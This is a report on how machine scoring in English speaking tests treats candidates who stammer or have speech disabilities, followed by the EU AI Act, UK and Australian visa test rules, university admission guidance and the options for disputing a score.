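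People with hearing loss may leave out sounds they can't hear well. If a missing "s" turns "students" into "student", the software may record a grammar mistake. Test takers with hearing loss may also have trouble hearing the question. ETS's *Accommodations for Test Takers with Disabilities or Health-related Needs* lists transcripts of the audio in the speaking section. A transcript would help with the interview, but in the repetition task, test takers would be reading aloud instead of repeating what they heard.

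A very soft voice is mainly a recording problem. The microphone picks up more background noise relative to the voice, and software may treat quiet syllables as silence. A better microphone might solve this, but it wouldn't help someone with dysarthria.

### Recognition of stammered speech

*J-j-j-just Stutter* (Sridhar and Wu, 2025) tested Whisper on 2,621 three-second clips from podcasts with people who stammer. Whisper-large-v3 had a word error rate of 23% on fluent clips and 42% on stammered ones, measured against the words the speaker intended. Both rates are high partly because such short clips give Whisper little context, so the gap between them is more informative than either rate alone.

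Whisper also made up text in 2.9% of stammered clips and 0.9% of fluent ones, down from 14% and 3.3% in the previous version. But when one speaker repeated a sound in the word "earth", the newer version transcribed it as "oink" six times.

Human listeners can also make mistakes. Sridhar corrected the labels on 653 clips, mostly because the original annotators had confused stammering with ordinary hesitation. A short silence with a strained voice is a block, but a long silence is probably thinking time if the voice is relaxed. Pause length doesn't capture this difference, and an untrained human marker may miss it.

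Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, compared 11 recognisers on 3,430 samples from interviews with people who stammer. They checked each transcript against the words the speaker intended, and against everything the speaker actually said, including repetitions. These are the word error rates for three of the best:

| Recogniser | Against intended words | Against everything said |
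|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | 13.9% | 22.0% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 16.1% | 25.0% |
| NVIDIA CTC | 27.4% | 17.2% |

Canary and Whisper use the words they have already transcribed to predict the next one, so they tend to leave out repetitions. The CTC model relies more on the sound at each moment and tends to keep them. The study had no fluent speakers for comparison, so it can't show how much of the error comes from stammering.

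An English test needs to keep a learner's "he go", which is a grammar mistake, but drop the extra word in "I I want", which isn't. A provider that picks a recogniser because it records learners' mistakes faithfully may therefore get one that also keeps every repetition. Smoothing can also change a speaker's meaning, as when Canary turned "just kind of bureaucratic stuff" into "just kind of your bureaucratic self".

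More suitable training data may help speech recognisers transcribe stammered speech. *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026) reports that training Whisper on synthetic stammered speech greatly reduced its errors on stammered input and also improved its transcripts of fluent speech. Results from synthetic Indonesian speech may not carry over to real speakers or to English. Sridhar and Wu cite an earlier project in which synthetic training data cut errors on stammered speech by only 5.7%.

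Evidence on the other conditions is harder to apply to English tests. Sridhar and Wu cite research showing that recognisers also perform poorly on the speech of deaf people and people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. But error rates for stammering are a poor guide to those for dysarthria or a cleft palate, which change the sounds themselves.

All these studies tested speech recognisers, and no published study appears to have run recordings of people who stammer through the scoring engine of TOEFL, PTE Academic or the Duolingo English Test. The usual checks of agreement between human and machine scores would hardly reveal a problem with how these candidates are scored. If 1% of candidates stammer, Duolingo's comparison across 1,922 sessions included about 19 of them, and even large errors in their scores would barely change the overall correlation. A provider could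 learn more by scoring the same recordings twice, once as spoken and once with the blocks and repetitions cut out.

### What the providers offer

ETS's *TOEFL iBT Bulletin Supplement for Test Takers with Disabilities or Health-related Needs* (2024) is the main source for the TOEFL rules, and its *TOEFL iBT Information Bulletin* (2026) gives the current review time. Pearson's *PTE Accommodations and Comfort Aids* covers PTE, and Naismith and colleagues describe Duolingo's options. IELTS's own site gives the main IELTS rules, and British Council's *Hearing or speaking difficulties* adds that extra time can cover speaking itself.

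| | TOEFL iBT | PTE Academic | Duolingo English Test | IELTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time | 25%, 50% or 100% | 25% | 50% per question | Available in speaking; no fixed amount |
| Who scores fluency | Mostly software | Software | Software | Human examiner |
| Exemption from speaking | Yes, but no speaking or total score | None listed | None listed | Yes, with an estimated score |
| Evidence | Documentation, with some shortcuts | Letter from a licensed medical practitioner | Supporting documents, if applicable | Test centre may ask for a medical certificate or similar |
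| Timing | Review takes four to six weeks | Apply six weeks ahead | Reply within three days | Apply six weeks ahead |

None of the three tests that use software lists human marking as an accommodation, though candidates can ask ETS and Duolingo for unlisted adjustments. PTE offers a human rescore only after the result, with the same fluency criteria.

Pearson acknowledges that computer scoring limits the adjustments it can make and that PTE "may not be suitable for all test takers". The medical letter it requires must show a disability with a substantial and long-term effect. For several conditions, ETS accepts a record of earlier accommodations instead of medical documents, but its form has no box for speech disabilities, so a candidate who stammers may have to tick "Other", which requires documentation.

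Extra time solves only part of the problem. If the second candidate in the example had twice as long, they could say all 108 words, but their rate would still be 72 words per minute. The number of long pauses would double from 9 to 18, and the invented formula would lower the score from 1.9 to 1.4. Counting pauses per minute would prevent that drop, but it wouldn't remove the original penalty. Candidates can also ask whether the extra time applies to the recording or only to preparation.

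People who stammer have asked for more varied help. Stamma (2023), a British charity, lists requests from candidates taking clinical exams with actors, such as telling examiners about the stammer beforehand, accepting other words for terms that are hard to say, adding breaks and allowing text-to-speech. An IELTS examiner could act on information about a stammer, but the three software-scored tests list no adjustment to the scoring.

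Duolingo's security rules may also cause difficulty, because looking away from the screen can lead to cancellation and some people who stammer look away during a block. Human proctors make the final decision, but a candidate who looks away when blocking should mention it when requesting accommodations.

### What a missing speaking score means

A TOEFL candidate with a speech disability can leave out the speaking section. *TOEFL iBT score scale update* explains that the total is the average of the four section scores, so a candidate without a speaking score has no total. The same guidance recommends that universities set a minimum for each section. An applicant with 5.5 each in reading, listening and writing would therefore have no score to meet a speaking or overall minimum.

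The score report shows that the applicant didn't take the section but doesn't include the reason. The applicant has to explain the gap and persuade the university to consider other evidence, such as an interview. ETS suggests that some candidates ask the university to waive the test requirement. By contrast, ETS no longer marks most scores from tests taken with extra time or breaks, so those applicants can keep their disability private.

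When IELTS exempts someone from the speaking test, it fills in the missing score with the average of the other three. IDP's *Hearing or speaking difficulties* confirms that severe speaking difficulties can justify an exemption. Someone who scores 7.5 for listening, 7.0 for reading and 6.5 for writing gets 7.0 for speaking, with a note on the report to explain this. The 7.0 is not evidence of how well the person speaks, and it may be too high or too low. But it lets the application go through the normal process, which makes the IELTS exemption more useful to most applicants than TOEFL's.

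With PTE and Duolingo, a candidate who stammers is more likely to get a low speaking score than no score. Duolingo averages the four skills, so a candidate with 125 in three of them and 85 in speaking gets 115 overall and misses a minimum of 120. Admissions staff who know what a stammer sounds like might realise from the Speaking Sample video that the candidate's English is better than the score suggests.

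### Whether fluency belongs in the score

All four tests treat fluency as part of speaking ability, which makes sense for most candidates. Someone who needs several seconds to find each word will struggle in a seminar even if every word is correct, and classmates will find the argument hard to follow. A test that ignored fluency would give this person the same score as someone who could say the same words without long pauses.

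British universities are replacing written coursework with live oral exams to prevent cheating with AI. *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence* (Hurst, 2026) argues that markers often take quick, smooth answers as a sign that a student knows the subject, and so mark down students who stammer for how they speak. Hurst, an associate dean at the University of York, wants universities to remove phrases such as "polished delivery" from their marking criteria unless a course explicitly assesses public speaking as a professional standard.

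Hurst also rejects the two usual accommodations, because 25% extra time doesn't resolve a silent block, and waiving the exam deprives students of practice and signals lower expectations. Hurst would rather let students record presentations in advance and answer questions in writing or in their own time. English tests already use recordings, which may be easier than facing an audience, but a 45-second limit with no preparation puts students under pressure again.

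*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), which describes oral exams run by AI, similarly warns that a live exam rewards fast speech, so it can underrate a student who understands the material but stammers or is thinking in a second language.

Hurst's argument is strongest for a subject such as chemistry, where the exam isn't meant to measure speech. An English speaking test is meant to measure it, so the argument doesn't justify dropping fluency for everyone, but it does apply to pauses unrelated to English. A pause to search for a word is evidence about a candidate's English, while marks lost for blocking on a word the candidate has ready are construct-irrelevant variance. Listeners have to wait in both cases, but stammering isn't evidence that a speaker doesn't know the language, whether that is English or Mandarin.

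A provider could ask for a short recording in the candidate's first language to see whether the same pauses occur there. The comparison would be rough, because a stammer can vary between languages and from day to day. A simpler solution is to leave fluency out of the score for candidates with a documented stammer and have a trained human mark the rest. Pearson already scores fluency separately, so it could do this more easily than a provider whose neural network produces only an overall score. Fluency influenced the other marks in Uehara's study, so markers would need specific training to prevent this. The score would be too generous to someone who stammers and also struggles to find English words, but that is a smaller error than treating every block as a gap in the candidate's English.

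## What regulators and universities require of machine-scored speaking tests

Test providers largely decide for themselves how thoroughly to check their scoring software for bias and how much of the evidence to publish. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 will legally require several of these checks from December 2027. Britain and Australia require many visa applicants to take an English test, but their public rules deal more with cheating than with scoring.

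### What the EU AI Act will require

The Act has its strictest rules for *high-risk* AI systems. Three entries in its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, could cover speaking tests:

| Wording in Annex III | Example |
|---|---|
| "to determine access or admission" | The engine behind a test that universities use for admission |
| "to evaluate learning outcomes" | Software that marks a university's speaking exam, or whose results steer what students practise next |
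| "assessing the appropriate level of education" | A placement test for English support courses |

A fourth entry covers software that watches for cheating during tests.

Annex III refers to a system's intended use, and providers sell these tests for admission. This weakens the objection that their software only supplies a score and universities decide whom to admit. The Act exempts systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task, unless they profile people by automatically evaluating their personal characteristics. A scorer that rates someone's command of English probably profiles them in this sense.

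For high-risk systems, the main duties are:

| Duty | What it could mean for a speaking test |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Look for foreseeable harms, such as a recogniser that mishears one accent, and reduce them |
| Data quality | Train and test the engine on recordings that represent the candidates, and check for bias |
| Documentation and records | Describe how the engine works and keep logs of its use |
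| Human oversight | Let trained people monitor the scores and overrule them |
| Accuracy | Reach a suitable level of accuracy and state what it is |

The Act sets no minimum for accuracy, so providers would still choose their own statistic and threshold. Human oversight doesn't require a person to hear every answer, and reviewing a random sample, as ETS does, might be enough. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for users, but when ETS runs its own engine, ETS is the user, so universities may never see those figures. Providers of education systems check their own compliance, as Duolingo does under its voluntary standards. Unlike those standards, the Act lets authorities demand the documents and impose fines.

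These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the law firm Cooley dates to 24 July 2026, postponed them. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. Even then, the Act won't apply to an engine already on the market until its design changes significantly. Today's engines could therefore stay exempt for a while, though providers update them often.

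The amendments may also make bias easier to study. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they extend the legal basis in EU data protection law for some processing of personal data to detect bias. EU law specially protects data about health and ethnic origin, so a provider needs a legal basis to check, for example, how its engine scores candidates who stammer.

The Act can apply to ETS, Duolingo, Pearson and Cambridge even though all four are based outside the EU. It covers any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, and also companies elsewhere if the system's output "is used in the Union". Suppose a student in Brazil takes TOEFL and ETS scores the answers in the United States. The Act should apply if the student sends the result to a Dutch university, but probably not if the result goes only to a university in Texas. The Texan university might still benefit from checks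 that ETS made for the EU, since the same engine would score the test.

### The UK's plan for its own test

The UK Home Office currently accepts several commercial tests for visas. It plans to replace them with its own test, which people would normally take at home. In its tender notice, the Home Office (2025) values the contract at £816 million including VAT, for up to eight years, and says it wants a service "underpinned by automation and efficiency". A later version of the notice specifies two formats, one with speaking and listening and one with all four skills, both covering levels A1 to C2.

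The 2025 notice gives the weight of each part of a bid:

| Part of the bid | Weight |
|---|---|
| Price | 40% |
| Identity checks, integrity and security | 12% |
| Social value | 10% |
| The English test itself | 4% |
| Marking and results | 3% |
| Artificial intelligence | 1% |
| Everything else | 30% |

When the Home Office evaluates bids, social value counts for more than the test, its marking and the AI combined. A bidder who scored 10 out of 10 on AI would gain half a point out of 100 over one who scored 5. The weights may understate how much the Home Office cares about marking, because bids must also reach minimum standards on critical questions. The detailed specification could contain conditions on automated scoring, but only bidders who sign a non-disclosure agreement can see it. The public notice doesn't specify whether people or software will mark the speaking test.

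Peers and MPs have asked about this. In July 2025 a Home Office minister, Lord Hanson, answered a question about algorithmic transparency and bias in the new test. He said the department follows the government's standard for publishing records of algorithms and its own AI policy (Parallel Parliament, *English Language*, 2025). Neither commitment includes comparing scores by first language. In a later answer, the Home Office promised an equalities impact assessment before the test goes live (Parallel Parliament, *Immigration*, 2025). By then it will have chosen its supplier, and a serious problem with the scoring would be expensive to fix.

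Ministers have been more specific about cheating. In April 2026 the Home Office said that controls against cheating, including cheating with AI tools and wearable devices, would be "a key factor" in judging bids, according to Parallel Parliament's *English Language* (2026).

The Home Office had planned to choose a supplier on 16 November 2026, but the test-preparation company Prepex found no award notice ten days later. Prepex also reports that the IELTS partners withdrew in March because they doubted that a fully remote test could be secure enough for immigration decisions. In January the government expected to introduce the test in late 2027 or early 2028 (Parallel Parliament, *Visas*, 2026). Until then, visa applicants need one of the approved commercial tests.

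### Australia and the redesigned TOEFL

Australia has kept the old TOEFL. Visa applicants must choose "Taking TOEFL for Australia" when they register, and the Department of Home Affairs' *Functional English* warns that the department may not accept other TOEFL results. According to a notice from Japan's Meiji University, this version keeps the format used before 21 January 2026 and the 0–120 scale. Candidates for Australia therefore still summarise what they have read or heard, while candidates for most other countries repeat sentences and answer an interviewer's questions.

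If ETS also kept the old scoring, a human still marks every spoken answer in the Australian version. ETS's *Go to Australia* confirms that candidates must go to a test centre but doesn't describe the scoring. A university that receives scores from both versions should treat them as different tests.

Australia had previously stopped accepting TOEFL for visas, from 26 July 2023 to 4 May 2024. The PIE News reported at the time that the department was reviewing an earlier redesign that had shortened the test. Britain and Canada continued to accept TOEFL.

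When it invited test providers to apply in 2022, the Department of Home Affairs said that it chooses tests with help from an independent panel of experts but is "not involved in the content or delivery of the tests". According to its *English Language Testing REOI Questions and Answers* for that round, providers had to submit evidence of fairness for key groups, such as those defined by ethnicity, gender, age or nationality. They also have to keep test records for at least seven years after their agreement with the department ends, partly for appeals. A revised version of a test generally needed a new application.

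None of this requires human marking. Australia accepted PTE Academic for years when software did all the scoring, and it accepts the revised test, in which software alone scores pronunciation and fluency. However, the Department of Home Affairs' *English language visa requirements* rules out any test taken entirely online, including the home versions of TOEFL and IELTS. This rule protects against impersonation, but software that misrecognises accented speech at home will probably do the same in a test centre.

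The department does adjust its score requirements when a test changes. After Pearson revised PTE Academic, the department lowered the overall score required for "functional" English, its lowest level, from 30 to 24 and raised the speaking score required for "superior" English. New research on how tests compare can also change a minimum. According to *Legislative changes for people seeking registration as an RMA*, OMARA, Australia's registration authority for migration agents, raised its TOEFL speaking minimum from 20 to 22 after ETS updated its comparison with IELTS, but kept its IELTS requirement at 6.5. A TOEFL speaking score of 21 would meet the old minimum but not the new one.

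### What universities ask for

Applicants often don't know which tests a university will accept. In June 2026 the UK Council for International Student Affairs (UKCISA), which advises on international students, warned of a "potentially confusing mix" of tests approved by the Home Office. Times Higher Education's *English test options ‘confusing’ international students* (2026) reports that UKCISA found "considerable uncertainty" about which of these tests universities accept. UKCISA wants universities to be clearer. A university could start by naming the version of each test it accepts, since TOEFL and PTE have both changed a great deal but kept their names.

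Some universities also set out how to judge a test. *English language tests for university admissions*, the University of Melbourne's guide for committees that choose tests, includes the principle "Humans are meaningfully involved in evaluating each test taker's use of language". PTE Academic seems to satisfy this, because people mark the content of its longer spoken answers. The Duolingo English Test does not, because software scores everything a candidate says. The new TOEFL probably doesn't either, because a person may never mark a candidate's answers if the engine has no difficulty with them.

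The guide justifies this principle by how much admission decisions affect people's lives. It doesn't show that adding a human makes scores more accurate, and the evidence on that is mixed. The University of Gothenburg's *Is the use of AI for Language Assessments Reliable Enough?* (2026) describes a dissertation that found "significant shortcomings" in automated assessment where results can be decisive. The university's summary presents this as a conclusion about language assessment in general, so it doesn't settle the question for speaking tests.

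Other parts of the Melbourne guide would be harder for providers to satisfy. Under the guide, committees should reject a test if the only available research on it is the company's own, and should disregard studies of tasks or scoring methods that the test no longer uses. The second rule would exclude much of the evidence for today's tests. Pearson's most detailed agreement figures date from 2018, and the study in which university staff and students rated Duolingo answers used older tasks. The rule is strict but sensible, because a university can learn little about a new scoring engine from a correlation measured on the old one.

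The guide also warns against tests that lead candidates to practise superficial tricks, such as speaking without pauses. Pearson's own researchers have described candidates speeding up to get higher scores from the software. The guide also advises committees to avoid a test if the score they need is at the end of its scale. This advice is about admission, but by the same reasoning Australia's visa requirement of 88 out of 90 for speaking is a poor use of PTE.

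Martin reports that at a Pearson event for admissions staff in November 2026, Sarah Hughes, Pearson's director of assessment, research and validity, said that a test should use AI only where it makes the test stronger, and that the biggest question to ask is why it uses AI at all. Other advice from the event was to expect openness and keep people accountable for decisions. Pearson has an interest in this advice because it sells PTE Academic, whose use of human markers now sets it apart from TOEFL and Duolingo.

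Hughes's question is still worth asking, including of Pearson. Pearson's answer for pronunciation is fairness, a claim that still needs published evidence. ETS's answer for the new TOEFL is partly speed, which helps applicants with deadlines but doesn't make scores more accurate.

### What an applicant can do about a disputed score

An applicant who thinks a speaking score is too low can usually take the test again or, with some tests, ask for a rescore. Which is better depends on what went wrong:

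| Possible cause | Taking the test again | Human rescoring |
|---|---|---|
| Nerves or an unlucky topic | May help | Won't help |
| A recognition error in one answer | May help | Should help |
| An engine that mishears the accent in every answer | Won't help | Should help |
| A prejudice that human markers share | Won't help | May not help |

Retaking works mainly through luck. Suppose an applicant needs 65 for PTE speaking but has a true score of 60. With Pearson's average error of 5.6 points at B2, the chance of reaching 65 in one sitting is about 19%. If the errors in different sittings are independent, the chance of reaching it at least once in three sittings is

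$$1-(1-.186)^3\approx .46$$

An applicant who can pay for three tests therefore has more than twice the chance of an applicant who can pay for only one. But if the engine regularly deducts five points for an accent that people understand easily, the true score of 60 already includes that deduction, and someone has to listen to the recording to find it.

Humans alone decide a PTE rescore, even for pronunciation and fluency. ETS also left its scoring engine out of score reviews under the system it used for TOEFL from 2019 to January 2026. If ETS has kept that rule for the new test, a review may be the first time a person hears the candidate's answers. IELTS candidates can also ask for a re-mark, but a human examiner has already marked them the first time.

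Duolingo employs people to check recordings for cheating, but clearing a candidate of cheating doesn't change the score. Universities receive the Speaking Sample with the results, though, so an applicant just below the minimum score could ask the admissions office to watch it. A university that agrees should have two or three people rate the recording separately.

Some tests let candidates retake a single skill, which helps those who missed only the speaking minimum. Australia accepts IELTS results with one retaken skill for eligible visas. The authority for migration agents also accepts them, but it refuses TOEFL's MyBest scores, which combine a candidate's best section results from different sittings. A university, a visa office and a professional body may each have a different rule, so applicants should check before they pay.

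People in the EU may also have a legal right to a human review. EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Where it allows them on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that an automated credit score is itself such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A university that rejects everyone below a fixed speaking score relies heavily on that score, so an applicant could make the same argument about a test scored entirely by software. The ruling concerned loans, however, and a court might treat university admission differently, especially if the university also considers other evidence of English.

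The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role that a high-risk system played in a decision. The right depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the section containing that definition among those the EU has postponed, so applicants probably can't use the right before December 2027. Even then, the organisation that makes the decision must provide the explanation, so a university that knows only the final score would have to ask the test provider how the software produced it.
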